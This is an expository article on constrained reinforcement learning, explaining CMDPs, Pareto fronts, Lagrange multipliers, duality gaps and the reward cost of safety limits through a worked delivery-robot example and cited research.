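# Constrained reinforcement learning and safety shields: what safety costs in reward, and how Pareto analysis measures it

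## Reward, cost and what counts as a trade-off

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do little or no harm in the process. Harm might mean a robot striking someone or a chemical reactor overheating. One way to meet this requirement is constrained reinforcement learning, which limits the average harm the agent's behaviour may cause and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit.

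The alternative is a shield, which checks each action as the agent runs and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. A limit on expected harm, by contrast, allows an occasional bad action as long as the average stays low. The shield is computed from a model of the environment, and it applies safety rules that designers can write in formal logic, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

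Either approach can reduce the reward the agent earns, since the actions that pay best are often the risky ones.

### States, policies, return and cost

At each step the agent is in a state, which describes its situation, and picks one of the available actions. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. The return is the total reward a policy collects. It is often discounted, meaning that reward arriving t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and γ make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

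Cost measures harm and is tracked separately from reward. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows a loop in which every action produces a reward signal and one or more cost signals. Cost is commonly set to 1 for each step on which the agent does something unsafe and 0 for every other step.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with such a cost and a limit on it. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and C(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is then to

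maximise R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] over all policies π,

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E is the average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. If there are several kinds of harm, each can have its own cost and limit.

Eitan Altman developed the framework in the 1990s, and Lim and Yoo (2026) still use it in this form in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*. They caution that the limit must be on the same scale as the cost, and that many tasks state the limit as an undiscounted sum over one episode (one run of the task from start to finish). With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a limit of 150 would forbid nothing.

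A small invented example helps. A delivery robot takes one of four routes in each shift:

| Route | Parcels per shift | Expected near-collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5 |
| Middle | 8 | 2 |
| Detour | 5.5 | 1 |
| Slow | 4 | 0 |

Reward is the number of parcels, cost is the number of near-collisions, and neither is discounted. A policy is either a single route or a set of probabilities that the robot uses to pick a route at random at the start of each shift. If the cost limit d is 2, Fast exceeds it and Middle is the best single route. If d = 0, only Slow is allowed.

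### Why harm gets its own number

Constrained reinforcement learning tracks unsafe behavior as a cost, separate from reward. A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every near-collision and use ordinary reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) makes the best-known case against doing so, and proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for the field.

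Their first reason is that nobody can work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before training. Suppose the robot's owner wants at most two near-collisions a shift and guesses a penalty of half a parcel for each. Fast then scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and Middle scores 8 − 1 = 7, so the robot takes Fast and has five near-collisions. If the owner overcorrects to three parcels each, Middle scores 8 − 6 = 2 and Slow scores 4, so the robot takes Slow and delivers half of what it could have delivered within the owner's limit. With four routes, anyone can check this on paper, but with a neural network controlling a walking robot, every guess takes a training run. Ray and colleagues also point out that too severe a penalty may prevent the agent from learning anything.

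The second reason is that a fixed penalty may produce a safe policy by the end of training without reducing the harm the agent causes while it learns.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated navigation tasks alongside the paper, uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fare is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. In the constrained version, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate, so nobody has to guess the right fine.

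Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements have a natural saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit d marks this point. This argument is weaker than the rest of their case because it fits a load limit on a bridge better than it fits near-collisions with people. Under d = 2, the robot gains nothing in the constrained problem by going from two near-collisions to none, though many pedestrians would care about the difference. Whoever sets d therefore has to choose a level below which they consider further reductions unimportant.

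A more obvious objection is that someone still has to specify the cost. Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told VentureBeat in *The limitations of AI safety tools* that a car instructed only to avoid collisions may drive two centimetres from other cars all day. Ray and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection, that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. They reply that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a learned cost would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment to support it. Cook's objection holds either way, but it applies equally to a penalty based on the same incomplete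 list of harms, so it is no reason to return to a single number that combines reward and cost.

A deeper objection to using a separate cost comes from the reward hypothesis of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds, without affirming or refuting it outright. If it held for every goal, a separate cost would be convenient but unnecessary.

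An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but a CMDP may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a 2020 blog post, shows this with two states. The agent starts on the left with some probability, say three quarters, and otherwise on the right. Only the first step counts. Starting on the right gives +1 on both the reward and a second quantity, which must average at least zero. On the left, staying put gives nothing, while moving right gives +1 on the reward and −1 on the second quantity. If the agent always moves from the left, the second quantity averages −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, it satisfies the constraint and averages a reward of 0.25. If it moves one time in three, the second quantity averages exactly zero and the reward averages 0.5, twice what it gets by never moving.

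No fixed reward function can single out that random policy, because under any fixed reward some non-random policy does at least as well. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express a wider class of problems, which includes constrained MDPs. A cost limit therefore cannot always be replaced by a fixed penalty in the reward.

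### Which safety, and which efficiency

The CMDP limits an average, which is rarely what people mean by "safe". *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The CMDP keeps the expected cost of overheating low over many episodes but does not prohibit individual cases of overheating.

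The Detour route averages one near-collision per shift. That average is compatible with very different robots:

| Measure | One near-collision every shift | Ten near-collisions in one shift out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number per shift | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a shift has any | 100% | 10% |
| Average over the worst tenth of shifts | 1 | 10 |
| Most in any one shift | 1 | 10 |

A CMDP treats the two robots as equally safe. A limit on the probability of any violation favours the robot with the rare bad shift, while the other measures favour the steady one. The average cost over the worst cases is called conditional value at risk, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions it as a replacement for expected cost when rare, severe events matter most. The strictest requirement is a limit that must hold with probability one, either on the total cost of every episode or on the cost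 at every step.

The meanings are related. If each violation has a cost of 1, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two kinds of constraint. Holding the expected number to 0.1 per shift therefore guarantees that at most a tenth of shifts contain a near-collision. The converse doesn't hold, since the robot with the rare bad shift meets the 10% limit but averages ten times the allowed 0.1 near-collisions per shift. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) arrives at the same one-way relation for a more carefully designed cost. The two constraints are equivalent only when the limit is zero. Costs are never negative, so an average of zero rules out any near-collision, which is why Slow passes every test in the table.

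Stricter definitions of safety usually reduce reward. Wachi and colleagues compare seven constraint formulations and observe that constraints which must hold with probability one tend to give more safety and less reward than those which must hold only on average.

Final cost also leaves out the harm done during training. A robot that settles on Slow after spending its first hundred shifts on Fast has a final cost of zero, despite about 500 near-collisions along the way. Many algorithms for cumulative constraints guarantee safety only once training has converged, and those that guarantee it during training mostly work with limits on each step. Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the cost of the average training episode, which can be compared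 directly with d. They acknowledge that a run that swings between terrible and harmless can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

"Efficiency" is also ambiguous. It can mean the reward of the finished policy (here, parcels per shift), sample efficiency (how many steps of experience the agent needs to reach a given reward), or computation, measured in elapsed time or hardware. Lim and Yoo show that two methods can rank differently by steps than by elapsed time. They trained agents under a cost limit in thousands of simulated environments at once, with short stretches of experience from each, and compared them with agents trained in the usual setting of a few environments and full episodes. For the same number of steps, the parallel version generally ended with lower reward, but its largest configuration, with 8,000 environments, reached comparable reward in substantially less time.

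The claim that "safety costs efficiency" is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the kind of safety, the kind of efficiency and the stage at which they were measured. For the delivery robot, a testable claim would be that lowering the limit on expected near-collisions from five per shift to two reduces the finished policy's deliveries by two parcels per shift. This claim does not cover how long the robot took to learn its route or what it hit while learning.

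### Dominance and the Pareto front

When each policy is scored on both reward and cost, some pairs of policies can be ranked only after someone states a preference between the two. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. These definitions work for any number of objectives, so explainability can be added to reward and safety later.

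For the robot, "better" means more parcels or fewer expected near-collisions. Middle would dominate a fifth route with 7 parcels and 3 near-collisions, so the owner would have no reason to choose that route. None of the original four routes dominates another, because every reduction in near-collisions down the table comes with a loss of parcels. All four are therefore on the Pareto front if the robot must commit to a single route.

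Detour drops off the front if the robot can choose at random. If it flips a coin before each shift and takes Slow on heads and Middle on tails, it averages (4 + 8)/2 = 6 parcels and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 near-collision. Detour also has 1 near-collision but delivers only 5.5 parcels, so the coin flip dominates it. The front then consists of Slow, Middle, Fast, every mixture of Slow with Middle and every mixture of Middle with Fast.

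Whether Detour is a bad choice depends on whether the owner applies the limit of one expected near-collision to the average over shifts or to the route taken on each shift. The coin-flipping robot takes Middle on half its shifts, and Middle has two expected near-collisions. If the limit applies to each shift's route, the coin flip is ruled out and Detour is again the best option. There may be other reasons not to randomise. Hayes and colleagues expect that patients would object to a random choice of medicine, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions the difficulty of accounting for a decision made by rolling dice.

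The front also helps distinguish reward given up for safety from reward lost for no gain in safety. Where random choice is acceptable, a training method that ends up on Detour earns half a parcel less per shift than the coin flip, which is exactly as safe by the measure in use. Similarly, in any experiment where an agent became safer and earned less, part of the lost reward may be due to the tighter limit and part to an algorithm that failed to reach the front.

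A cost limit can rank points on the front, which dominance alone cannot do. When Ray and colleagues rank trained agents, they count every agent that breaks the limit as strictly worse than every agent that keeps it. They then compare the agents that keep it by dominance, on return and on cost rate over training. For the robot with d = 2, the first part of that rule ranks Fast, with ten parcels, below Slow, with four.

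## How much reward a tighter cost limit takes away

Write V*(d) for the highest expected return that any policy can reach while it keeps its expected total cost at or below d:

V*(d) = max R(π) over all policies π with C(π) ≤ d.

Tightening the cost limit takes away reward equal to the drop in V*(d) between the old limit and the new one, where V*(d) is the most reward any agent can earn while meeting limit d. This drop depends on the task, not on the training method, though a badly trained agent may earn less than V*(d).

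The best achievable return, V*, never rises as the cost limit d falls. Every policy that satisfies a limit of 2 also satisfies a limit of 5, so the looser limit allows all the same policies and may allow better ones. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that with several constraints, relaxing any of them also cannot lower the best return. How fast V* falls as d tightens is harder to determine.

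### Why the price of safety never drops

V* is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. So as d falls, each unit of tightening reduces the reward by at least as much as the one before. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that V* is concave, using a description of a policy by how much time it spends in each state.

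The occupancy measure ρ(s, a) of a policy is the discounted number of times that it visits state s and takes action a there:

ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Return and cost are then weighted sums, R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) and C(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in ρ, but neither is linear in the policy's action probabilities.

Occupancy measures also form a convex set: any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. With finitely many states this follows from a bookkeeping rule. Visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from other states:

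Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = β(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a),

where β(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. Any non-negative ρ that satisfies these equations belongs to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total for that state. The equations are linear, so if two occupancy measures satisfy them, their average does too.

Averaging two policies' occupancy measures differs from averaging the policies state by state. Suppose that under one policy a robot goes through a narrow corridor on every shift and drives fast there, while under another it uses the corridor on one shift in ten and drives slowly. With an equal average of the occupancy measures, the robot should drive fast in the corridor on 50% of shifts and slowly on 5%, so when it is in the corridor it should drive fast with probability 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Averaging the policies state by state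 would make that probability 50%, and the robot would then drive fast there on only 27.5% of shifts.

The rest of the proof is short. Take the best policy under a limit d₁ and the best under d₂, and blend their occupancy measures with weights μ and 1 − μ. By linearity, the blended policy costs at most μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂ and earns exactly μV*(d₁) + (1 − μ)V*(d₂). It satisfies the blended limit, so the best policy under that limit earns at least as much:

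V*(μd₁ + (1 − μ)d₂) ≥ μV*(d₁) + (1 − μ)V*(d₂).

For the delivery robot, which may pick its route at random, the whole curve fits in a table:

| Cost limit d | Best policy | V*(d), parcels per shift | Parcels lost per unit of tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Fast | 10 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | Middle, mixed with Fast | 8 + ⅔(d − 2) | ⅔ |
| 0 to 2 | Slow, mixed with Middle | 4 + 2d | 2 |

Tightening the limit doesn't reduce reward while d stays above 5, because the robot's expected number of near-collisions never exceeds five, even without a limit. Lowering d from 5 to 2 reduces deliveries by two parcels in total, and lowering it from 2 to 0 reduces them by another four while preventing fewer near-collisions than the first step.

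An owner who measures the loss between limits of 5 and 2 and extends the line to zero would expect 6.67 parcels from a robot with no near-collisions, but would get 4. Because V* is concave, extrapolating from loose limits always underestimates the loss at tight ones.

### The multiplier as a price

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a charge per unit of cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

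For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc, since λd is constant. The maximum, g(λ), is at least V*(d) when λ ≥ 0, because the best policy within the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so its value of L is at least its return. The smallest g(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 is the tightest of these upper bounds on V*(d). The duality gap is the difference between this bound and V*(d).

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition), and policies can use any probability distribution over actions in each state. The proof combines the concavity of V* with a standard theorem of convex analysis.

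The robot under a limit of 1 shows the theorem at work. For each route, the table gives parcels minus λ times the excess over one near-collision:

| λ | Slow | Detour | Middle | Fast | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | −2 | 7 |

The lowest ceiling is 6, at λ = 2, and V*(1) is also 6. The best λ is also the slope of V* at d = 1, and this is no accident. At the best λ no policy scores above V*(d) on the Lagrangian, so every policy satisfies R(π) ≤ V*(d) + λ(C(π) − d). Applying this to the best policy under some other limit d′ gives

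V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ(d′ − d).

A straight line with slope λ therefore touches the curve at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. At a corner, such as d = 2, lines with different slopes meet this condition. Every λ from ⅔ to 2 is optimal there, because loosening the limit gains ⅔ of a parcel per unit and tightening it loses 2 parcels per unit.

Tercan and Ozay point out that, with this inequality, someone who has solved the problem once and knows λ can put an upper bound on the best return under every other limit without solving it again. Their main subject is what happens when the agent's starting state changes. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a CMDP may not. A robot that began half its shifts at another depot would have a different curve and a different λ, so a λ measured in one setting should be checked before it is used in another.

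Even with a zero gap, a fixed penalty cannot single out a random policy. At λ = 2, every mixture of Slow and Middle scores 6, including mixtures that break the limit. Training methods that adjust λ as they go must also handle this tie.

### What an average permits, and the price of ruling out chance

Under a limit of 1, forbidding randomisation leaves the robot with Detour instead of the coin flip between Slow and Middle and lowers its reward by half a parcel per shift.

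The reward lost by tightening the limit d varies a great deal with d. Single routes earn 4 parcels for limits below 1, 5.5 from 1 up to 2, 8 from 2 up to 5, and 10 from there on, so their reward is a step function of the limit and not concave. When the limit tightens from 2 to 1.9, a robot confined to one route loses 2.5 parcels, while a robot that may randomise loses 0.2. From 1.9 to 1, the first loses nothing more and the second loses another 1.8. Without randomisation, the loss depends mostly on whether the limit crosses a step.

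The duality gap equals this loss. For any fixed λ, some single route attains g(λ), as the table above shows, so banning mixtures leaves the upper bound at 6 but lowers the best permitted return to 5.5. The same holds in any finite discounted CMDP, because fixing λ turns it into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

The coin flip earns its extra half parcel by taking Middle, which exceeds the limit, on half its shifts. Under a limit of 3, the best policy takes Fast, which has five expected near-collisions, on one shift in three. Because cost is never negative, a limit on the average ensures that at most a fraction 1/k of shifts can have a cost of k times the limit or more. With d = 1, this still allows ten near-collisions on one shift in ten.

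Learning algorithms can also introduce this kind of randomisation. The method in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) produces a sequence of policies and picks one uniformly at random. The guarantee covers the average over the sequence, so an individual policy may break the limit.

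Averages over time raise a similar problem. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) object in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* that the usual measure of violation during learning lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. Under a limit of 2 per shift, a robot that takes Slow for three shifts and Fast for two has ten expected near-collisions in five shifts. That averages 2 per shift, so its total violation is zero. They prefer "strong violation", which adds up only the excesses and is 6 for this robot. Their examples are power grids, where repeated overloads wear out equipment, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm.

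The stricter measure is still an average within each episode. Under a limit of 1, a robot that tosses a coin each morning to choose between Slow and Middle has no strong violation, because each morning's policy has an expected cost of 1. A robot that alternates between the two routes daily exceeds the limit every second day. Yet over a year both robots cause about the same number of near-collisions, and both have days when two are expected. An owner who cares about harm in a single shift should limit the cost of each shift and accept the lower reward.

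### Pricing a safety margin

All of this assumes a known environment. A learner has to estimate costs from experience, so a policy with an estimated cost of d may actually exceed that limit. The usual remedy is to train under a lower limit, d − Δ, so that underestimating the cost by up to Δ doesn't break the true limit. This margin lowers the best achievable reward by V*(d) − V*(d − Δ).

Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, bound this price by Δ times the multiplier λ′ of the tightened problem. To see why, take the best policy π under the original limit and score it on the Lagrangian of the tightened problem:

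V*(d − Δ) ≥ R(π) − λ′(C(π) − d + Δ) ≥ V*(d) − λ′Δ.

The left-hand inequality holds because, with no duality gap, V*(d − Δ) is the highest score that any policy gets. The other holds because C(π) ≤ d. Tercan and Ozay's inequality supplies a minimum to go with this maximum, so that

λΔ ≤ V*(d) − V*(d − Δ) ≤ λ′Δ,

where λ is the multiplier before tightening. If the robot's limit falls from 3 to 1, λ is ⅔ and λ′ is 2, and the loss must lie between 1.33 and 4 parcels. It is 2.67.

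Using the upper bound requires a limit on how large λ′ can be. Any policy whose cost is strictly below the tightened cost limit provides one. The gap between that policy's cost and the tightened limit is its slack. λ′ is at most the best return achievable under the tightened limit minus this policy's return, divided by the slack. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses the bound in this form. Singh and colleagues use a cruder version that replaces the difference in returns with the full range of possible rewards.

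Mixing policies explains why the slack belongs in the denominator. Let ζ be the largest slack of any policy, which is d minus the lowest achievable cost. An agent can create a margin Δ by following its safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time, so the same margin requires that policy more often when ζ is smaller. Under a limit of 2, the robot can create a margin of 0.5 by taking Slow on a quarter of its shifts. This loses an average of one of the four parcels that separate Middle from Slow. If the safest route instead had 1.5 expected near-collisions, ζ would be 0.5, and the same margin would require that route on every shift.

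This argument gives an upper bound on λ, and the true value may be much lower. The robot's λ stays at 2 as d falls to 0, while the bound, which is the reward range divided by the slack, or 6/d, grows without limit. At d = 0 no route has any slack, so Slater's condition fails, every λ from 2 upwards is optimal, and no margin is possible.

An agent with a margin that never shrinks loses more reward the longer it runs. Singh and colleagues study agents that run indefinitely under a limit on average cost per step. They show that a fixed margin lowers the bound on cumulative cost, and raises the bound on lost reward, by amounts proportional to running time. For the robot under a limit of 2, a permanent margin of 0.1 means 200 fewer parcels and 100 fewer near-collisions over a thousand shifts.

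They also prove a lower bound in which λ reappears as an exchange rate. For any learning algorithm there is an environment in which

(reward shortfall) + λ · (cost above the limit) ≥ 0.015 √(DSAT),

both summed over T steps and averaged over chance. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D measures how long it takes to get from one state to another. Past a certain point, then, a learner can reduce its reward shortfall only by running up cost, at the rate λ. In their simulation of a wireless transmitter that had to save power while keeping its queue short, an older actor-critic algorithm lost less reward than their own method but overshot the queue limit by much more. Ranking the two on reward alone would have put the wrong one first.

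Several recent results express the price of a margin in data. They distinguish "relaxed feasibility", where the final policy may exceed the limit by a small ε, from "strict feasibility", where it may not exceed it at all. In both cases its return must be within ε of the optimum. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, count the episodes needed by an agent that learns by acting, with H steps in each episode. Buckley and colleagues count queries to a simulator that can start from any state and action, and they allow m constraints. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

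| Result | Violations up to ε allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Buckley and colleagues, simulator queries | mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | m³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |

In Liu and colleagues' setting, requiring the cost to stay within the limit, rather than almost within it, multiplies the bound by (H/ζ)², where H is the number of steps per episode and ζ is the slack. With 100 steps per episode, the factor is 100 for a slack of 10 and 400 for a slack of 5.

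The ζ² comes from the margin that Buckley and colleagues choose. With a single constraint, they tighten the limit by Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ/20. Their bound on the multiplier λ is roughly 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), so the reward lost to the margin, λΔ, is at most about ε/10 whatever the slack ζ. When the slack is smaller, each unit of tightening can take away more reward, but the margin is proportionally thinner. A thinner margin requires more accurate cost estimates, and their error after N samples of each state and action shrinks like 1/√(N(1 − γ)³). Getting this error below Δ takes N proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²), which is the bound in the table. The finished policy therefore earns nearly as much as it would have without the margin, but learning it takes more data when the slack is small.

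The relaxed bound of Liu and colleagues matches the known lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, so a constraint with a little tolerance requires essentially no extra data. Their strict bound matches a lower bound for learners with a simulator, which suggests that the ζ² factor is inherent to the problem. The m³ factor probably isn't, since Buckley and colleagues trace it to how their proof discretises the multipliers and cite earlier work with a bound that grows only in proportion to m. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) also uses ζ to measure difficulty in problems with linear structure. In all these results, "no violation" describes the final policy, not the episodes the agent spent learning it.

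The slack is usually unknown. Buckley and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate, though any positive underestimate works if the learner takes more samples. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proposes a way to find a good safe policy without breaking the limit during the search. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest slack any policy could have and a pessimistic estimate of the slack of the policy it has selected. It stops searching once the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. After that, reward losses scale with one over the largest slack. Under a limit of 2, an owner who knew only of a route with 1.9 near-collisions would have a slack of 0.1, and the bound on reward loss would be twenty times worse than with Slow, which has a slack of 2.

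Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, instead starts with a wide margin, while its estimates are poor, and narrows it as data arrive. They prove that strong violation stays nearly constant as the number of episodes T grows, while the reward shortfall grows like T^(5/6). Some earlier methods have a shortfall that grows only like √T, but their strong violation also grows like √T, and their guarantees apply to an average of many policies, not to the latest one. Other earlier methods have guarantees for the latest policy, but their shortfall and strong violation both grow like T^(6/7) or faster. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, FlexDOME's rate gives a shortfall of 100,000 and the √T rate gives 1,000. These are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller, but they suggest that keeping violation near zero during learning can reduce reward far more than a margin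 on a finished policy does.

### Where concavity fails

The proof of concavity assumes that any blend of two permitted policies is also permitted, and that the blend's cost is the weighted average of their costs. The first assumption fails if policies are not allowed to randomise. It can also fail if the policy is a neural network of limited size, because the network may be able to represent two policies but not their blend.

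Paternain and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose the network can imitate any policy closely enough that, in every state, the action probabilities differ by at most ε in total. The value found through the multiplier is then within

(B₀ + λ_ε B) · ε/(1 − γ)

of V*(d), where B₀ and B are the largest sizes of the reward and the cost, and λ_ε is the multiplier of a slightly tightened problem. They describe this as almost no price, and for small ε and ample slack it is. With γ = 0.99, though, the formula multiplies the imitation error by 100, and λ_ε can be large when little slack remains.

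The assumption about the network is also stronger than it looks. The paper acknowledges that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can steer a robot left or right around a pillar, but it can't represent a policy that goes left half the time and right the other half. That policy's distribution has two peaks, and a single mean between them would steer the robot into the pillar.

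A small experiment in the same paper shows the effect. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges, and the shorter route used the unsafe one. When the agent solved the problem exactly for each λ, the duality gap was almost zero. When it had to treat groups of neighbouring squares as one state, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with very large groups the agent never learned a successful policy.

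Proportional blending can fail when the limit is on the probability of harm. Suppose the robot passes the same junction twice in a shift, and each time it takes the shortcut it gains one parcel and has one near-collision. If it takes the shortcut with probability p each time, regardless of what happened before, it gains 2p parcels on average, and the chance of at least one near-collision is 1 − (1 − p)². Limiting this chance to 50% allows p to be at most about 0.29, which gains about 0.59 parcels. If the curve of reward against the limit were concave, the robot could gain at least 1 parcel at 50%, because it can gain 0 parcels at 0% and 2 at 100%.

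Giving the robot memory fixes the curve here. If it tosses a coin at the start of each shift and follows the result throughout, it takes both shortcuts on half its shifts and averages one parcel. But this concentrates the harm in those shifts, because after one near-collision the limit gives the robot no reason to avoid another.

Concavity can fail when the limit applies to the worst cases, even if the policy has memory. Suppose that each route produces exactly its expected number of near-collisions every time, and that the owner limits the average over the worst tenth of shifts. The best policy is Slow under a limit of 0, with 4 parcels, and Middle under a limit of 2, with 8. Concavity would require at least 6 parcels under a limit of 1. A coin toss between Slow and Middle averages 6, but it breaks that limit because all of its worst shifts have two near-collisions. The robot could meet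 the limit by taking Middle on at most one shift in twenty and Slow on the rest, but it would then average only 4.2 parcels. The best policy under this limit is Detour, with 5.5.

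## How constrained training keeps a policy within its limit

The curve V*(d) gives the reward of the best policy under each cost limit d, but a training algorithm has to find that policy without knowing the environment. Most algorithms do so by adjusting the multiplier λ during training. The average reward and cost of the policies they produce along the way can match those of the best policy, even when each individual policy either exceeds the limit or stays below it.

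### Adjusting the price during training

The Lagrangian method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a while and estimate its return R and its cost C.
2. Improve the policy on R − λC with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Change λ to λ + η(C − d), or to zero if that is negative. η is a step size.

The third step raises λ when cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when cost is below the limit. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 1, η is 0.3, its estimates are exact, and the second step always finds the best route for the current λ:

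| Update | λ | Best route | Near-collisions minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | +4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Middle | +1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Middle | +1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | Middle | +1 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | Slow | −1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.8 | Middle | +1 | 2.1 |

From the fourth update on, the robot alternates between Middle, which scores higher when λ is below 2 and has twice the permitted near-collisions, and Slow, which scores higher when λ is above 2 and has none. The two routes average 6 parcels and 1 near-collision, the best result possible under this limit, but an owner who stops training at any point gets a robot that always takes the same one of these routes.

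The table also shows why training starts badly. λ begins at zero, so as long as it stays positive, it equals η times the sum of the excesses so far. It can reach 2 only after the robot has accumulated an excess of 2/η near-collisions, about 7 for η = 0.3 and 200 for η = 0.01. Convergence proofs for the method have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that these slow updates may lead to many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

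### Right on average, wrong at each step

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that if the agent keeps updating λ while it acts, its long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible gap between the cost and the limit. They assume that some policy meets the limit with a margin, that rewards and costs are bounded, that the estimates are unbiased, and that the agent always follows a policy that is optimal for the current λ.

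If each route always produces its expected number of near-collisions, B is 4 for the robot. The shortfall is then guaranteed to be at most 2.4 parcels for η = 0.3 and 0.08 for η = 0.01. A smaller step size improves the guarantee on reward but lengthens the initial period of violation.

The theorem does not guarantee that any single policy in the sequence is good. Even at the best λ, Slow and Middle tie with the optimal mixture, so an algorithm could pick either of them instead.

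Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example where the tie includes every policy. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to a site, and from a site it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. The optimal policy chooses between its two available actions with equal probability. With a multiplier for each site, the agent returns to the base as often as it can if both multipliers are below 1. If one site's multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays at that site permanently. The best multipliers both equal 1, but all policies then score the same, so knowing these multipliers doesn't help identify the optimal policy.

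One option is to store every policy from training and draw one at random, but with neural networks this requires storing a very large number of parameter sets. Averaging the parameters into a single network doesn't solve this, because the resulting policy is not the average of the stored policies.

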